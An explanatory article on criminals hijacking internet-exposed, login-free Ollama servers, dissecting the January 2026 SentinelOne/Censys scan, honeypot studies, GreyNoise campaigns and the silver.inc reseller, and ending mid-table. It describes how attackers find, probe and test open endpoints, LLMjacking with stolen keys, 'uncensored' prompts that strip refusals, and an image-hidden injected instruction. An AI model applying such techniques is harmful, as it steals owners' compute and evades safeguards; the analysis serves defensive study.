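# Criminal hijacking of self-hosted open-weight language models: the SentinelOne and Censys warning of January 2026

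## Self-hosted models and the January 2026 warning

On 29 January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys warned that criminals could hijack AI models run by other people. These large language models, which write text in reply to requests, run on home computers, company machines and rented servers instead of in the data centres of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Thousands of these machines accept requests from anyone on the internet without a password. A criminal who finds one can use it to write spam, disinformation or phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), and no AI company can notice the misuse.

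The technical version of the warning is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, working with Censys, which maps machines reachable on the internet. Over 293 days, their scan found about 175,000 exposed computers running open-weight models in 130 countries. Reuters, which had the research exclusively, reported more bluntly that criminals can "easily commandeer" computers running open-source models and could direct them to produce spam, phishing content or disinformation beyond the reach of the big platforms' security measures. The insurance trade journal Carrier Management also ran the Reuters story.

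Nearly all of this is about what could happen. The exception is a claim by Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, SentinelOne's executive director for intelligence and security research, who told Reuters that the AI industry's discussions of security ignore a "surplus capacity" already in use for all sorts of purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". *Silent Brothers* contains no case to back this claim. SentinelLABS documented which machines are reachable and how their owners set them up, but not a spam run or phishing campaign that a stranger produced on one of them.

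The remark also doesn't specify who the criminals are. Someone who runs a model at home with its refusals switched off to write scam letters is misusing their own computer, which is a real problem but not hijacking. Reuters listed potential illicit uses ranging from hacking and fraud to child sexual abuse material, then described what the researchers found in system prompts, the instructions on how to behave that a model receives before any user writes to it. A server's owner normally writes these prompts, so they are better evidence about owners than about intruders.

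Some retellings presented possible misuse as fact. SentinelOne and Censys had not shown that hackers were already exploiting thousands of models for scams, phishing and disinformation, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, reported that they were.

### Open-weight models and what Ollama does with a request

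A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Running the model to get output is called inference. The software computes a likely next token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word) from the user's text, adds it to that text and repeats the process. Each token takes a lot of arithmetic, so people run models on graphics processors (GPUs) where they can, and access to someone else's GPU is valuable.

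OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Customers send requests and get text back, and the company can apply platform safeguards (account checks, limits on the number of requests, abuse detection and bans). An open-weight model, which the press usually calls open-source, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are the families that SentinelLABS found most often.

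A self-hosted model runs on a computer that its user owns or rents. People self-host mainly for privacy and to avoid paying for every token. But the laboratory that released the weights can't see how people use their copies, and the user is responsible for securing the machine.

Ollama is a widely used free program that makes self-hosting easy. *Probllama*, a June 2024 analysis by the security company Wiz, describes its two parts: a client, which the user types into, and a server, which runs the model. The server takes requests over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, so they can come from another machine or from a client other than Ollama's own.

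A request is very short. Ollama's example for developers contains a model name, gemma3, and a prompt, "Why is the sky blue?" It goes to port 11434, a numbered channel on which one program on the computer receives traffic. If the model is not already in memory, the server loads it from disk onto a single GPU if it fits, and otherwise across several GPUs or partly into ordinary memory. The server then runs inference and returns the text. By default, according to Ollama, it handles one request per model at a time, queues up to 512 more and answers the rest with an error. The model stays in memory for five minutes afterwards. The sender can override the owner's setting by asking in the request for the model to stay there indefinitely.

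The server does not check who is asking at any point in this sequence. Ollama states in its documentation that the local API, the interface through which programs send these requests, does not require authentication. Users need to sign in only to use the company's cloud models, publish a model or download a private one. If a stranger can reach the server, their requests join the same queue as the owner's.

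### How a private server becomes public

A normal installation of Ollama has no login, which is defensible because only the computer it runs on can reach it. The program listens on 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself.

Owners change this setting, called OLLAMA_HOST, when they want to use the model from a laptop in another room or share it with colleagues. On Linux, the owner opens the Ollama service's configuration, adds a line that sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0:11434, and restarts the program. The address 0.0.0.0 makes the model available on every network the machine is connected to, including the internet if that is one of them.

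SentinelLABS describes this as a single configuration change. That is about right for a rented server with its own public address, unless a firewall blocks the port. A home computer usually sits behind a router that drops unrequested traffic from outside, so its owner will normally also have had to configure the router to let the port through.

Users can also expose a model less deliberately through Docker, a popular tool for running programs in containers, which are sealed packages containing everything the program needs. A program in a container is unreachable from outside until the user publishes one of its ports, and Ollama's command for starting its container does this with the option `-p 11434:11434`. *Port publishing and mapping*, a page in Docker's manual, warns that publishing ports is "insecure by default" because Docker opens the port on all of the machine's addresses, including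 to the outside world, if the command names no address. The option `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` would keep the port local, but Ollama's instructions use the shorter form.

A firewall may not help someone who has copied that command. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German guide for owners, that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, has no effect because Docker routes traffic past it.

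Owners can also expose a model by following Ollama's documentation, which explains how to put the server behind the web server Nginx or make it reachable through the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. None of these instructions includes a login, so the owner has to know to add one. Other software can expose the model too. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's NemoClaw exposed an Ollama API without a login on Windows machines. An attacker could reach it by DNS rebinding, a trick that makes a web page in the owner's browser send requests to a machine on the owner's side of the firewall.

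Published accounts disagree about whether Ollama is open "by default" because the default depends on the version installed. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama*, a security company's account of an Ollama flaw from May 2026, says the program listens on all network interfaces by default. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* blames owners who misconfigured it. Wiz reported in 2024 that the ordinary Linux installation listens only on the machine itself, while the Docker version listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all interfaces. The documentation for both products confirms this, so Cyera's statement is true only of the Docker version. Neither version requires a login by default.

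"Misconfigured" is also a little unfair to people who ran the official Docker command. It is unclear how many of the open servers are theirs, because a published Docker port and a changed setting look the same from outside. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that most people deploy Ollama through Docker with default settings. If that is right, much of the exposure comes from people copying that command rather than choosing to make their servers public.

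### Hijacking without a break-in

From here on, "open endpoint" means a network address at which a model server accepts requests from the public internet without a login. A criminal can hijack one by sending it a request, without guessing a password or exploiting a flaw. Clark (2026) makes this point in *LLMjacking evolved* about an intruder whom the security company Sysdig watched in June 2026. The intruder found an Ollama server, confirmed that it responded, and pointed a tool at it. Clark adds that taking computing power this way is still illegal.

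Sysdig's term for such theft, LLMjacking, first referred to attacks on paid cloud models. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a post of 6 May 2024, described intruders who broke into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They copied cloud credentials from the system and used them to try to reach paid AI models at the victim's expense. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, and Brucato found signs that they meant to resell the access. The post's much-repeated figure of over $46,000 a day in costs to the victim is a calculated worst case. Brucato assumed that Anthropic's Claude 2 would run around the clock at its limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four cloud regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

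In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defined the term as any illegal access to a language model, usually through stolen credentials. Clark now applies it to open Ollama servers too. The $46,000 figure does not apply to these servers, however, because the owner of a self-hosted model is not billed per token. The owner loses electricity and the use of the hardware instead. The one exception involves Ollama's own cloud, where the company sells access to models. A server whose owner has signed in will pass requests to those models under the owner's account, including requests that arrive through the local API. Cornelißen warns that strangers could use the account this way, though the number of open servers that are signed in is unknown.

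So far, "hijacking" has meant that an attacker uses the model to generate text, without taking the owner's files, and the owner pays for the electricity.

The word can also mean reaching data or software that the owner has connected to the model. Many organisations let a model search their internal documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. SentinelLABS gives the example of a stranger who asks such a system which API keys (passwords for programs) appear in the company's code. It rates exposed systems with tool calling, a model's ability to output a structured request for a program to run, as the most severe risk it found. The model only writes the request, and other software has to carry it out. Someone who calls a bare Ollama server gets the request back as text, and nothing else happens on the owner's machine. The danger arises when the owner's own application,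 which searches the documents or runs the commands, is also reachable.

An attacker can also take control of the computer itself, but this usually requires a software flaw. Wiz found one in Ollama in 2024. An attacker could write files anywhere on a server's disk by making it download a specially prepared model. In Docker installations, the attacker could then run any program. Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the flaw and released it three days later, but it protects only owners who install it.

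Most of what SentinelLABS describes as resource hijacking is use of the model. This is far easier than taking control of the machine, which Reuters' phrase about commandeering computers suggests, and it does the owner much less harm.

### The scenarios in the warning

AI companies have reported that criminals and state-backed groups use their services for spam, phishing and disinformation. SentinelLABS argues that an open endpoint lets attackers do the same work at "zero marginal cost", which helps most where an operation needs volume. The saving applies only to writing the text, so it matters only to the extent that text was expensive before. A phishing campaign also needs addresses, a way past spam filters and a website that collects the passwords, and an Ollama server supplies none of these.

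The claim that hijacking lets criminals evade platform safeguards is the easiest to accept as stated. No fraud team watches an open endpoint, and there is no user account to ban. But criminals can also evade these safeguards by downloading the same weights and running them on their own computers. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026), researchers describe open-weight models that approach the leading companies' models in hacking ability and give attackers more options outside monitored services, while underground markets sell models with their restrictions already defeated. Hijacking adds computing power that criminals don't pay for, without a rental contract that has a name on it.

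The remaining scenario is disguise, which SentinelLABS calls "identity laundering". Many of the open endpoints are on home internet connections, and websites tend to trust traffic from a household more than traffic from a data centre, so an attack sent from one of these machines could slip past defences that judge visitors by their address. The attacker would need access to the owner's connected software or control of the computer, because a server that only generates text sends its answer back to whoever asked and contacts nobody else. SentinelLABS' example requires a model that can read images, a malicious instruction hidden in an image, and a connected tool that acts on it.

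## What the scan by SentinelOne and Censys measured

SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 different hosts running Ollama during 293 days of scanning in 2025, but they can't have seen more than about 25,000 on an average day. Most press coverage used the larger figure, which is easy to misread as the number of hosts open at once.

A scanner sends a short request to one internet address after another and records what comes back. An open Ollama server gives anyone who asks a full list of its models, with their sizes and compression formats, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) notes that a single request is enough to get it. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations from 130 countries and 4,032 autonomous systems (networks run by one operator, such as an internet provider or cloud company). The scan covered only Ollama, so the total leaves out people who run open-weight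 models with other software.

### How many machines the total represents

SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts, about 63,000, only once in the 293 days, and these hosts accounted for less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, an average of roughly 240 per host. The remaining hosts, about 89,000, appeared 19 times on average.

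The scan made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, an average of about 24,700 a day. If the scanner sometimes recorded a host twice in one day, the average number of different hosts per day was lower.

SentinelLABS never defines "host". In internet scanning the word usually means an IP address, and SentinelLABS describes no way of recognising a machine after its address has changed. Many internet providers change their home customers' addresses from time to time. If each address counts as a host, a home computer that got a new address every week would be counted as 42 hosts over the scan. Rented servers can also change address when their owners delete and recreate them.

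SentinelLABS saw a great many hosts only once or a few times. Machines that change addresses would produce this pattern, but so would people who open a server for an afternoon and then close it, and the published figures don't separate the two. The number of machines is probably well below 175,108, though nobody can calculate how far below. The count of 23,000 persistent hosts is more reliable, since each of them kept one address for more than 100 observations. But it would miss a home computer that is always on and often changes address, which would appear instead as a series of short-lived hosts.

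SentinelLABS also identifies 5,000 hosts, just under 3% of the total, that combine high capability with high availability. On average, they were up 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models. Criminals would most want these hosts, because a server that disappears after a day is little use for a long campaign. SentinelLABS doesn't explain how it calculated uptime or what it counted as high capability.

### Countries and networks

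About 30% of the hosts were in China and 20% in the United States, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the UK as the rest of the top ten. It puts China's share at a little over 30%, which is less than half, although it calls this the "vast majority" of exposures. In China and the United States, the hosts cluster around data centres and big cities. Virginia, where many cloud companies have their buildings, has 18% of the American hosts, and Beijing has 30% of the Chinese ones.

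These shares are based on host counts, so changing addresses can distort them too. China's share is only about half as large in two later snapshots. LeakIX, which runs its own scanner for exposed services, found 12,269 open servers in February 2026, of which 1,712 (14%) were in China. According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in November, with 1,130 (15%) in China and 1,306 in Germany, which ranked first. Frequent address changes on Chinese networks could explain the difference, as could differences in how well the scanners reach machines in China.

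It is harder to establish how many of the hosts are in people's homes. SentinelLABS sorted the networks by type of operator and found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet providers. It then grouped the same data into broader tiers and found 32% on telecoms and residential networks and another 32% on the networks of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate and attributes the difference to the difficulty of classifying networks. Depending on the method, 16% or 19% of the labels were empty. Between about a third and just over half of the hosts were probably on the sort of network that serves homes, though some of those will have been in offices.

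LeakIX denies that its 12,269 servers are "hobbyist setups on home networks" and points to the hosting companies at the top of its list: Amazon's AWS with 1,686, Hetzner with 1,004, OVH with 773 and Contabo with 634. But these four account for only a third of its total. LeakIX's count also conflicts less with SentinelLABS's findings than it seems to. SentinelLABS found that servers at small hosting companies stayed online and often had models running, while home machines stored more models but ran them only intermittently. A one-day count therefore includes a larger share of rented servers, and a smaller share of home machines, than a count over ten months.

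### Small models, heavily compressed

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or the days on which it saw each host. The most common set-up was two or three models, found on 41% of hosts, while 1.46% of hosts had 20 or more.

Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. Owners also compress models through quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Laboratories often release weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding them to about 4 bits shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters goes from about 16 gigabytes to 4 or 5, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Of the formats SentinelLABS observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit.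 One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was on 48% of hosts.

Censys had found much the same in September 2025, when it measured the models on open Ollama servers for *Ollama Drama* (2025). About 87% took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only about 1% took up more than 50. A criminal who picked an open endpoint at random would probably find a small compressed model on modest hardware, far less capable than the models OpenAI or Anthropic sell.

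SentinelLABS also found models that could process images on 22% of hosts, and "thinking" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on 26%. Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which means that a model can write requests to use tools, whether or not its owner has connected any.

SentinelLABS worries that, because the models are so similar, a flaw in the way one popular format handles certain text could affect a large share of the exposed machines at once, though it doesn't name such a flaw.

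### Why other counts are lower

Nearly every other count of open Ollama servers is a snapshot. Censys' own count from a single day in September 2025 is the most useful comparison, because that day falls within the period of the joint scan. insecurestack searched Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet, and longform.social (2026) compared Shodan's results with those of Censys. The security company Intruder instead drew its targets from public records of website certificates, choosing names that begin with "ai." or "llm." and names associated with popular AI software (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*).

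| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts with Ollama on any port |
| Censys | Same day | 10,600 | The same, minus suspected honeypots |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers without a login |
| Marr | Early 2026 | Over 5,200 | Servers with AI-related names |
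| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Worldwide results in Shodan |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | 25,000–30,000 | Shodan and Censys compared |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers |

Censys' count of 21,100 fits well with the joint scan's daily ceiling of 24,700. The difference between 21,100 and 175,108 therefore seems to come almost entirely from adding up ten months of sightings.

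Another Censys study supports this. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 44 AI products on 164,088 addresses in October 2025. Censys lists Ollama among the software it analysed. All 44 products together occupied fewer addresses at one time than the joint scan attributed to Ollama alone. A Censys preview had put the October figure at 183,000 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but Ollama would have had to make up nearly all of that to match the joint scan's count.

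By July 2026 the total for the 44 products had risen to 267,915. That growth is weak evidence about Ollama, because n8n, a program for automating office tasks, accounted for 113,926 of the addresses. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that this was more than twice the number for the next product, the AI agent OpenClaw. Ollama must therefore have had fewer than about 57,000 addresses.

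insecurestack does see an explosion in the number of open Ollama servers. Cisco had used Shodan to look for them in September 2025 and found 1,139, so over 25,000 in April 2026 is a 22-fold increase. insecurestack accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole rise. It would be an odd coincidence, however, if the servers had multiplied by 22 and ended up close to the 21,100 that Censys had already found in September. Most of the increase must be Shodan catching up. insecurestack's 25,000 is also a worldwide figure, of which about 7,600 servers were in the European Union.

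Rapid7's count of 7,675 is the most recent and one of the lowest, but it doesn't prove that owners have been closing their servers, because different companies' scanners reach different machines. Only repeated scans by the same company, using the same method, would show a trend.

The highest figure appeared in May 2026, when Cyera warned that the Bleeding Llama flaw put more than 300,000 exposed servers at risk. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeated the figure. Cyera's figure is at least ten times longform.social's figure of 25,000 to 30,000 from the same month. If all 300,000 servers were open at one time, Shodan and Censys both missed about nine in ten of them.

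### Decoys and servers that don't answer

Some of the "open servers" are honeypots, decoys that security researchers put online to record what intruders do. The best available estimate is that honeypots made up about half of the hosts in Censys' September 2025 count. Censys became suspicious because over 50% of the 21,100 hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those offered 49 or more different services. A real server rarely offers that many, but a decoy benefits from looking like as many targets as possible. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

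This rule of thumb may have removed some real servers, and it would have missed any decoy that imitates only Ollama. *Silent Brothers* doesn't mention honeypots, so it is unclear whether its total of 175,108 includes them. Halving that total would not reliably correct for them, because the share of decoys on one day may differ from their share over ten months. If SentinelLABS did leave them in, they probably make up a larger share of the 23,000 persistent hosts than of the rest, since a decoy is only useful while it stays online.

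A real server may also not answer a stranger's prompts. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 remaining hosts, trying every model each host listed, and about 1,500 answered at least one question. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to its 5,200 or so servers and got a reply from 1,652, or 31%. Cisco had found 18% of servers open in the same way in September 2025, but the two percentages can't show a trend because Intruder and Cisco chose their servers so differently. Marr nevertheless takes the higher figure as a sign that the problem is growing.

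Logins probably explain only some of the failures to answer. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found a login on 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds. Censys thought that timeouts might explain why some servers answered only one of its questions, and a slow machine could easily fail to answer either. An attacker who waited longer for replies would find somewhat more than 1,500 usable servers. Still, that figure is the closest thing to a count of Ollama servers that strangers could use on a given day, and it is less than 1% of the number in the headlines.

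### System prompts as evidence of intent

SentinelOne and Censys used system prompts as evidence of harmful purposes. According to Carrier Management, the researchers could read these in roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those "could potentially" enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* includes neither the 7.5% figure nor a test for what counts as enabling harm.

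Nobody knows the rate for the other three quarters. Some of those models may have no system prompt, and others may receive one from an application with each request, where a scanner can't see it. So the researchers had evidence for a share of 1.9%, but the true share could be higher.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" templates, which are system prompts that tell the model to drop its refusals. It calls this a lower bound because it could count only the prompts it could see. The count would also leave out models whose refusals someone had removed by changing the weights, since those models need no special prompt.

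SentinelLABS interprets the repeated wording as a pattern rather than isolated experiments. The repetition could also come from people downloading the same ready-made model or copying the same text from a forum. Some people want uncensored models for purposes other than crime, such as writing violent or sexual fiction or testing security software. Some of the prompts might not have been written by the owners, because anyone who reaches an open endpoint can create a model on it with their own prompt, as insecurestack points out.

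Most of the replies that Censys and Intruder published are mundane. When Censys asked the models to repeat their prompts, the most common answer, at 9%, was a stock introduction from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Intruder sent "Hello" and got replies from a wellbeing adviser, an assistant for managing cloud servers and a model that addressed the user as "Master". Models often describe themselves wrongly, so the replies aren't firm evidence of what the servers were for, but they don't suggest a network built for fraud.

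At least one retelling left out the qualification on the 7.5% figure. The web address of a Dawan Africa (2026) story preserves a headline about researchers flagging that share of "open source AI systems for potential criminal use". The address reads as 75 percent because web addresses drop the decimal point, but the article gives the figure correctly. Applying 7.5% to all 175,108 hosts would give about 13,000 computers set up in ways that could enable harm, but neither SentinelOne nor Censys reported that number.

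### Who used the hosts, and for what

A scan records how a server is set up at that moment, but not the requests other people send to it. The closest it can come to measuring use is checking which models are loaded in memory, because Ollama normally unloads a model soon after the last request. insecurestack checked 254 servers in the European Union at various times of day and night and found a model loaded on 8% to 12% of them. Somebody had probably used those servers very recently, but it could have been the owner, a customer or a hijacker.

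The owners may not know either. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX, so a stranger's prompts can leave no record on the machine. Outsiders often can't tell who the owner is. As insecurestack points out, a rented server running Llama looks the same whether it is a student's project or part of a company's customer service.

The scan therefore can't support Guerrero-Saade's remark that some of the use is "obviously criminal". He may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from records of the requests, such as the logs of a honeypot or of a server whose owner had turned logging on.

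The OECD's entry, which changed the researchers' "could" to "are being exploited", has the same error in its classification. The OECD's monitor distinguishes hazards from incidents. It lists the warning as an incident with "realized harms", such as scams and disinformation campaigns, even though its explanation under the entry states that the news article describes no "single discrete incident". Anyone who uses the database to count cases of actual harm from AI will therefore include one that the researchers did not find.

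## How attackers find, test and catalogue open endpoints

Most visitors to an open model server never ask it to generate text. In late October 2026, Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection, put 14 decoys online that looked like carelessly configured model servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked which models the server had, which version of the software it ran, or whether it was working. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request to generate text.

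Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and within a week they were receiving requests from 700 to 1,000 addresses a day. Many of these requests may have been harmless, because researchers and criminals request a model list in the same way. Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers during those four weeks, so its scans may be among them.

### Finding a server

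Attackers can search for open servers themselves. Ollama normally uses port 11434, and IPv4, the older and still the main internet address system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Hinton notes that Censys scans all the public ones. An attacker's program can scan the same addresses on that port alone and collect the model list from every server that responds.

The attacker can also search the results of a scan that Shodan or Censys has already run. Cisco's researchers used Shodan to find about 1,100 open servers in ten minutes, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). The server's owner can't notice the search because it doesn't contact the server.

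Public records of website certificates are another starting point. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Intruder used them to assemble a list of just over 2 million hosts. These records can lead to a model behind an ordinary web server that a scan of port 11434 would miss.

The model list then shows which servers are worth hijacking. LeakIX found one with Llama 3.3 taking up 42 gigabytes of graphics memory, some with more than 30 models loaded, and some with models their owners had fine-tuned. Most open servers hold much smaller models, but an attacker can find the exceptions by sorting the lists by size.

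### Checking that the model is real

A model list can be wrong, because anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can copy a small model and give it the name of a large one. The list can also be entirely made up. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, was set up to look like a powerful private AI server offering Ollama and four other AI programs to anyone who connected.

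Attackers ask questions to check whether a real model is answering. The most common type at Vectoral's decoys was a riddle about a farmer who has 30 sheep, all of which run away except 20. The correct answer is 20, but a model that misinterprets the wording subtracts and answers 10. The senders changed the numbers every time, so a decoy with a stored answer to one version would fail the next. Another visitor asked for the code "b4k" to be reversed, its digit raised by three and its letters capitalized. A decoy with a few stock phrases is unlikely to produce the correct reply, "K7B".

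One client sent the same request 6,408 times, or about once every six minutes if it kept going for the whole four weeks. The request told the model to multiply 17 by 19 and reply "ROUTER_OK 323". This looks like a routine check that a server is still up, sent by a program that shares out work among several servers. It can't have been a test of arithmetic, because the request contains the answer. If the client was such a program, somebody had already put the decoy on a list of servers to use.

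### GreyNoise's two campaigns

On 8 January 2026 GreyNoise, a security company that studies internet scanning, reported 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys since October. The most common prompt in the larger of two campaigns was "hi", so "attack" is used broadly here.

The smaller campaign, which ran from October to January, used Ollama's function for downloading models. This normally fetches them from a registry, an online library of models. The senders instead gave the address of a registry they controlled. If a server contacted it, they would know that the server accepted commands from strangers and could make outgoing connections. They also tried to make servers contact them through a function for handling text messages from Twilio, a communications company.

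GreyNoise traced these requests to 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the requests had the same technical signature, which suggests one shared tool. They peaked at Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, because they confirmed their successes through a callback service that security testers commonly use. That inference is reasonable, but criminals can use the same service, and GreyNoise thought the scale and holiday timing suggested people who were going beyond the limits of legitimate research.

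The larger campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of all the sessions GreyNoise recorded, and tried more than 73 models. The requests were for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as well as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, and used both OpenAI and Google formats.

GreyNoise believes they were looking for misconfigured proxies. Such a proxy is a program that sits between a company's applications and a paid AI service and adds the company's key to each request. If the proxy has no login, a stranger can use GPT-4o or Claude at the company's expense without seeing the key. This target differs from the open-weight computing power in the SentinelOne and Censys warning, because an ordinary Ollama server doesn't provide access to GPT-4o or Claude. The same sweep could also have found self-hosted models, since it covered open-weight families too.

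| Test prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same, plus today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| How many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

These add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions, so either some sessions contained several prompts or the count includes other visitors. GreyNoise suggests that the senders kept the questions bland to avoid triggering security alerts.

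The changing riddles that Vectoral recorded are a better test of a model's ability than the strawberry question. Many models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they process tokens instead of letters, and a newsletter article, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, calls the question an effective test of whether a model is close to the state of the art. But the question had been famous since 2024, so by the time of the campaign a small model could easily have learned the answer from its training data.

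GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets. Its best evidence is that it had already seen both addresses try to exploit more than 200 known flaws. Arghire's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* notes that one of these was in a TP-Link home router. This history makes it less likely that the senders were well-meaning researchers. The newsletter treats it as proof that they weren't, but hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another, so the earlier attacks could have been someone else's.

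GreyNoise also argues that 80,000 requests "represent investment". That is less convincing, because they average one request every 12 seconds, which a simple script on a cheap rented server could manage. The target list is an inference from the pattern of requests, but a plausible one, since it is hard to see why anyone would check 73 models so methodically and then discard the results.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

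The most detailed account of a business selling hijacked AI is *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), which appeared on 28 January 2026, the day before the SentinelOne and Censys warning. It describes about 35,000 sessions on decoys that Cohen and Fogel's employer, the security company Pillar, ran in December and January.

A network of bots reportedly scans the internet for open AI servers, and computers linked to a website called silver.inc then test what the bots have found. They try placeholder keys such as "sk-test", list the models and assess the quality of the answers. Silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

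Cohen and Fogel found that silver.inc's tests came on average 2 to 8 hours after public scanning activity. They infer that the operation either watches public scan results or does its own scanning. Elsewhere in the post, they state as fact that the attackers use Shodan and Censys. The delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because Pillar's decoys received an average of 972 sessions a day and almost any test would have come a few hours after some scan. Better evidence would be a group of decoys that Shodan and Censys had not listed and that silver.inc never tested.

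The evidence is weakest on whether silver.inc sold access to the servers it tested. Pillar's decoys recorded tests of open servers, including Ollama servers, and silver.inc openly sells access to AI models. But Cohen and Fogel's overview doesn't describe a decoy receiving a paying customer's request, which would show that the tested servers were being sold. Pillar could look for this by buying access from silver.inc, sending an unusual sentence through it and watching for that sentence on its decoys.

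Silver.inc's prices also fit commercial models better than hijacked Ollama servers. Cohen and Fogel write that the victims pay full retail price for the stolen use, which is true of someone whose key to a paid service has leaked but not of someone running Llama on their own graphics card. A small compressed Llama is also a poor substitute for the models of 30 providers, although a dishonest seller might try to pass it off as one of them. Silver.inc could have got its supply from open proxies or stolen credentials. Lenhard had described a similar market in June 2026, where resellers offered cheap access to American models using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

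Pillar has good evidence that somebody connected with a reseller was testing self-hosted servers, but much weaker evidence that the reseller's customers ever used one.

Cohen and Fogel attribute silver.inc to someone called "Hecker", because its administration page greets visitors with "Hiii I'm Hecker". They also link it to another website, nexeonai.com, through shared technical settings. These details help identify who runs silver.inc, but they don't show where it gets what it sells.

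The number of sessions that belong to silver.inc is probably well below 35,000. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* attributes all 35,000 sessions to the operation, but Cohen and Fogel describe them more broadly as sessions aimed at exposed AI infrastructure. They add that by late January 60% of attack traffic came from what they consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other software.

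### The address that GreyNoise and Pillar have in common

One of the two IP addresses in GreyNoise's larger campaign, 204.76.203.125, is in a range that Pillar ties to silver.inc. Pillar advises companies to block the whole range, which consists of the 256 addresses beginning with 204.76.203. GreyNoise's eleven days also fall within the two months that Pillar studied.

The two companies may well have been watching the same people, but the addresses don't prove it. GreyNoise lists the address under Pfcloud, a hosting company in the Netherlands, and Cohen and Fogel say that silver.inc uses "bulletproof" hosting there, meaning a host that ignores complaints about its customers. Such a host attracts many criminals, and two of them can rent neighbouring addresses without knowing each other. GreyNoise's other address, which sent 62% of the sessions, belongs to a different network and lies outside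 Pillar's range.

If it was the same group, that would weaken the case that silver.inc sold hijacked Ollama servers. GreyNoise saw someone using this address to look for leaked access to commercial models, which a shop offering them at a discount would need.

### Names that strangers left behind

Decoys show what visitors try to do, but not how many real servers they have reached. Rapid7 approached this from the other side on 10 November 2026 by reading the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, it found model names suggesting that a stranger had been there. Cornelißen gives the numbers for each kind of trace:

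| Trace in the model list | Servers |
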